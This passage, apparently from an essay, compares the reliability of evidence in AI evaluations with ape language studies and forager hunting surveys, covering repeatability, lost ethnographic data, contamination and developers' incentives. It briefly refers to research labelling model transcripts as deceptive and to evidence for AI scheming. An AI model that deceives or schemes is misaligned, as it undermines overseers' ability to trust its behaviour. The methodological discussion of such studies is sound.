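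The comparison holds well for this kind of evidence, because a researcher who labels a model's transcript "deceptive" has to interpret behaviour, as Washoe's observers did and as a coder does with a line about women and lizards. The paper's warning applies less to a benchmark on which a program checks whether code runs, because nobody has to guess what the model meant. Such a benchmark has other faults. Weak evidence for scheming also isn't evidence of safety. Similarly, Terrace's videotapes undermined the claim that Nim had learned grammar, but they didn't settle what other apes or other teaching methods might achieve.

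### Where the comparisons break down

Researchers can repeat an AI test far more easily than a study of apes or foragers. The Nim study took years and had only one ape. A researcher with access to a model can run it a thousand times, then change one sentence of the instructions and run it again. When Apple's researchers claimed that reasoning models collapsed on hard puzzles, Lawsen answered within days with new runs. The critique of the hunting survey took ten months to be accepted by a journal, and Ember's recount came a decade after Lee's chapter.

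Nobody can redo the ethnographies. Ruth Landes's Ojibwa informants of the 1930s are dead, and by the 2010s no Agta woman under 45 had ever hunted. Critics can reread the texts and find miscoded societies, as Venkataraman's group did, but they can't ask any more questions about who killed small game such as hares. If the original observers paid little attention to women, some of the evidence about women's hunting is lost.

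The people producing the evidence also have different interests. An AI company gains customers and investors from a high score and can test many versions until it gets one. Anderson's team could gain attention from a surprising result, but the foraging societies didn't choose which ethnographies represented them. Errors in AI scores are therefore more likely to come from deliberate optimisation, though the hunting survey shows that errors can lean strongly one way without it.

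Repeating an AI test also has limits. Because of contamination, the same test may not measure quite the same thing on a newer model. AI models also change quickly, whereas the way foragers lived in the twentieth century is fixed, so a better survey in 2030 could still correct the one from 2023. By then, a model scored in 2025 may have been withdrawn by its developer, and nobody would be able to check the score unless the testers had kept the model's outputs.
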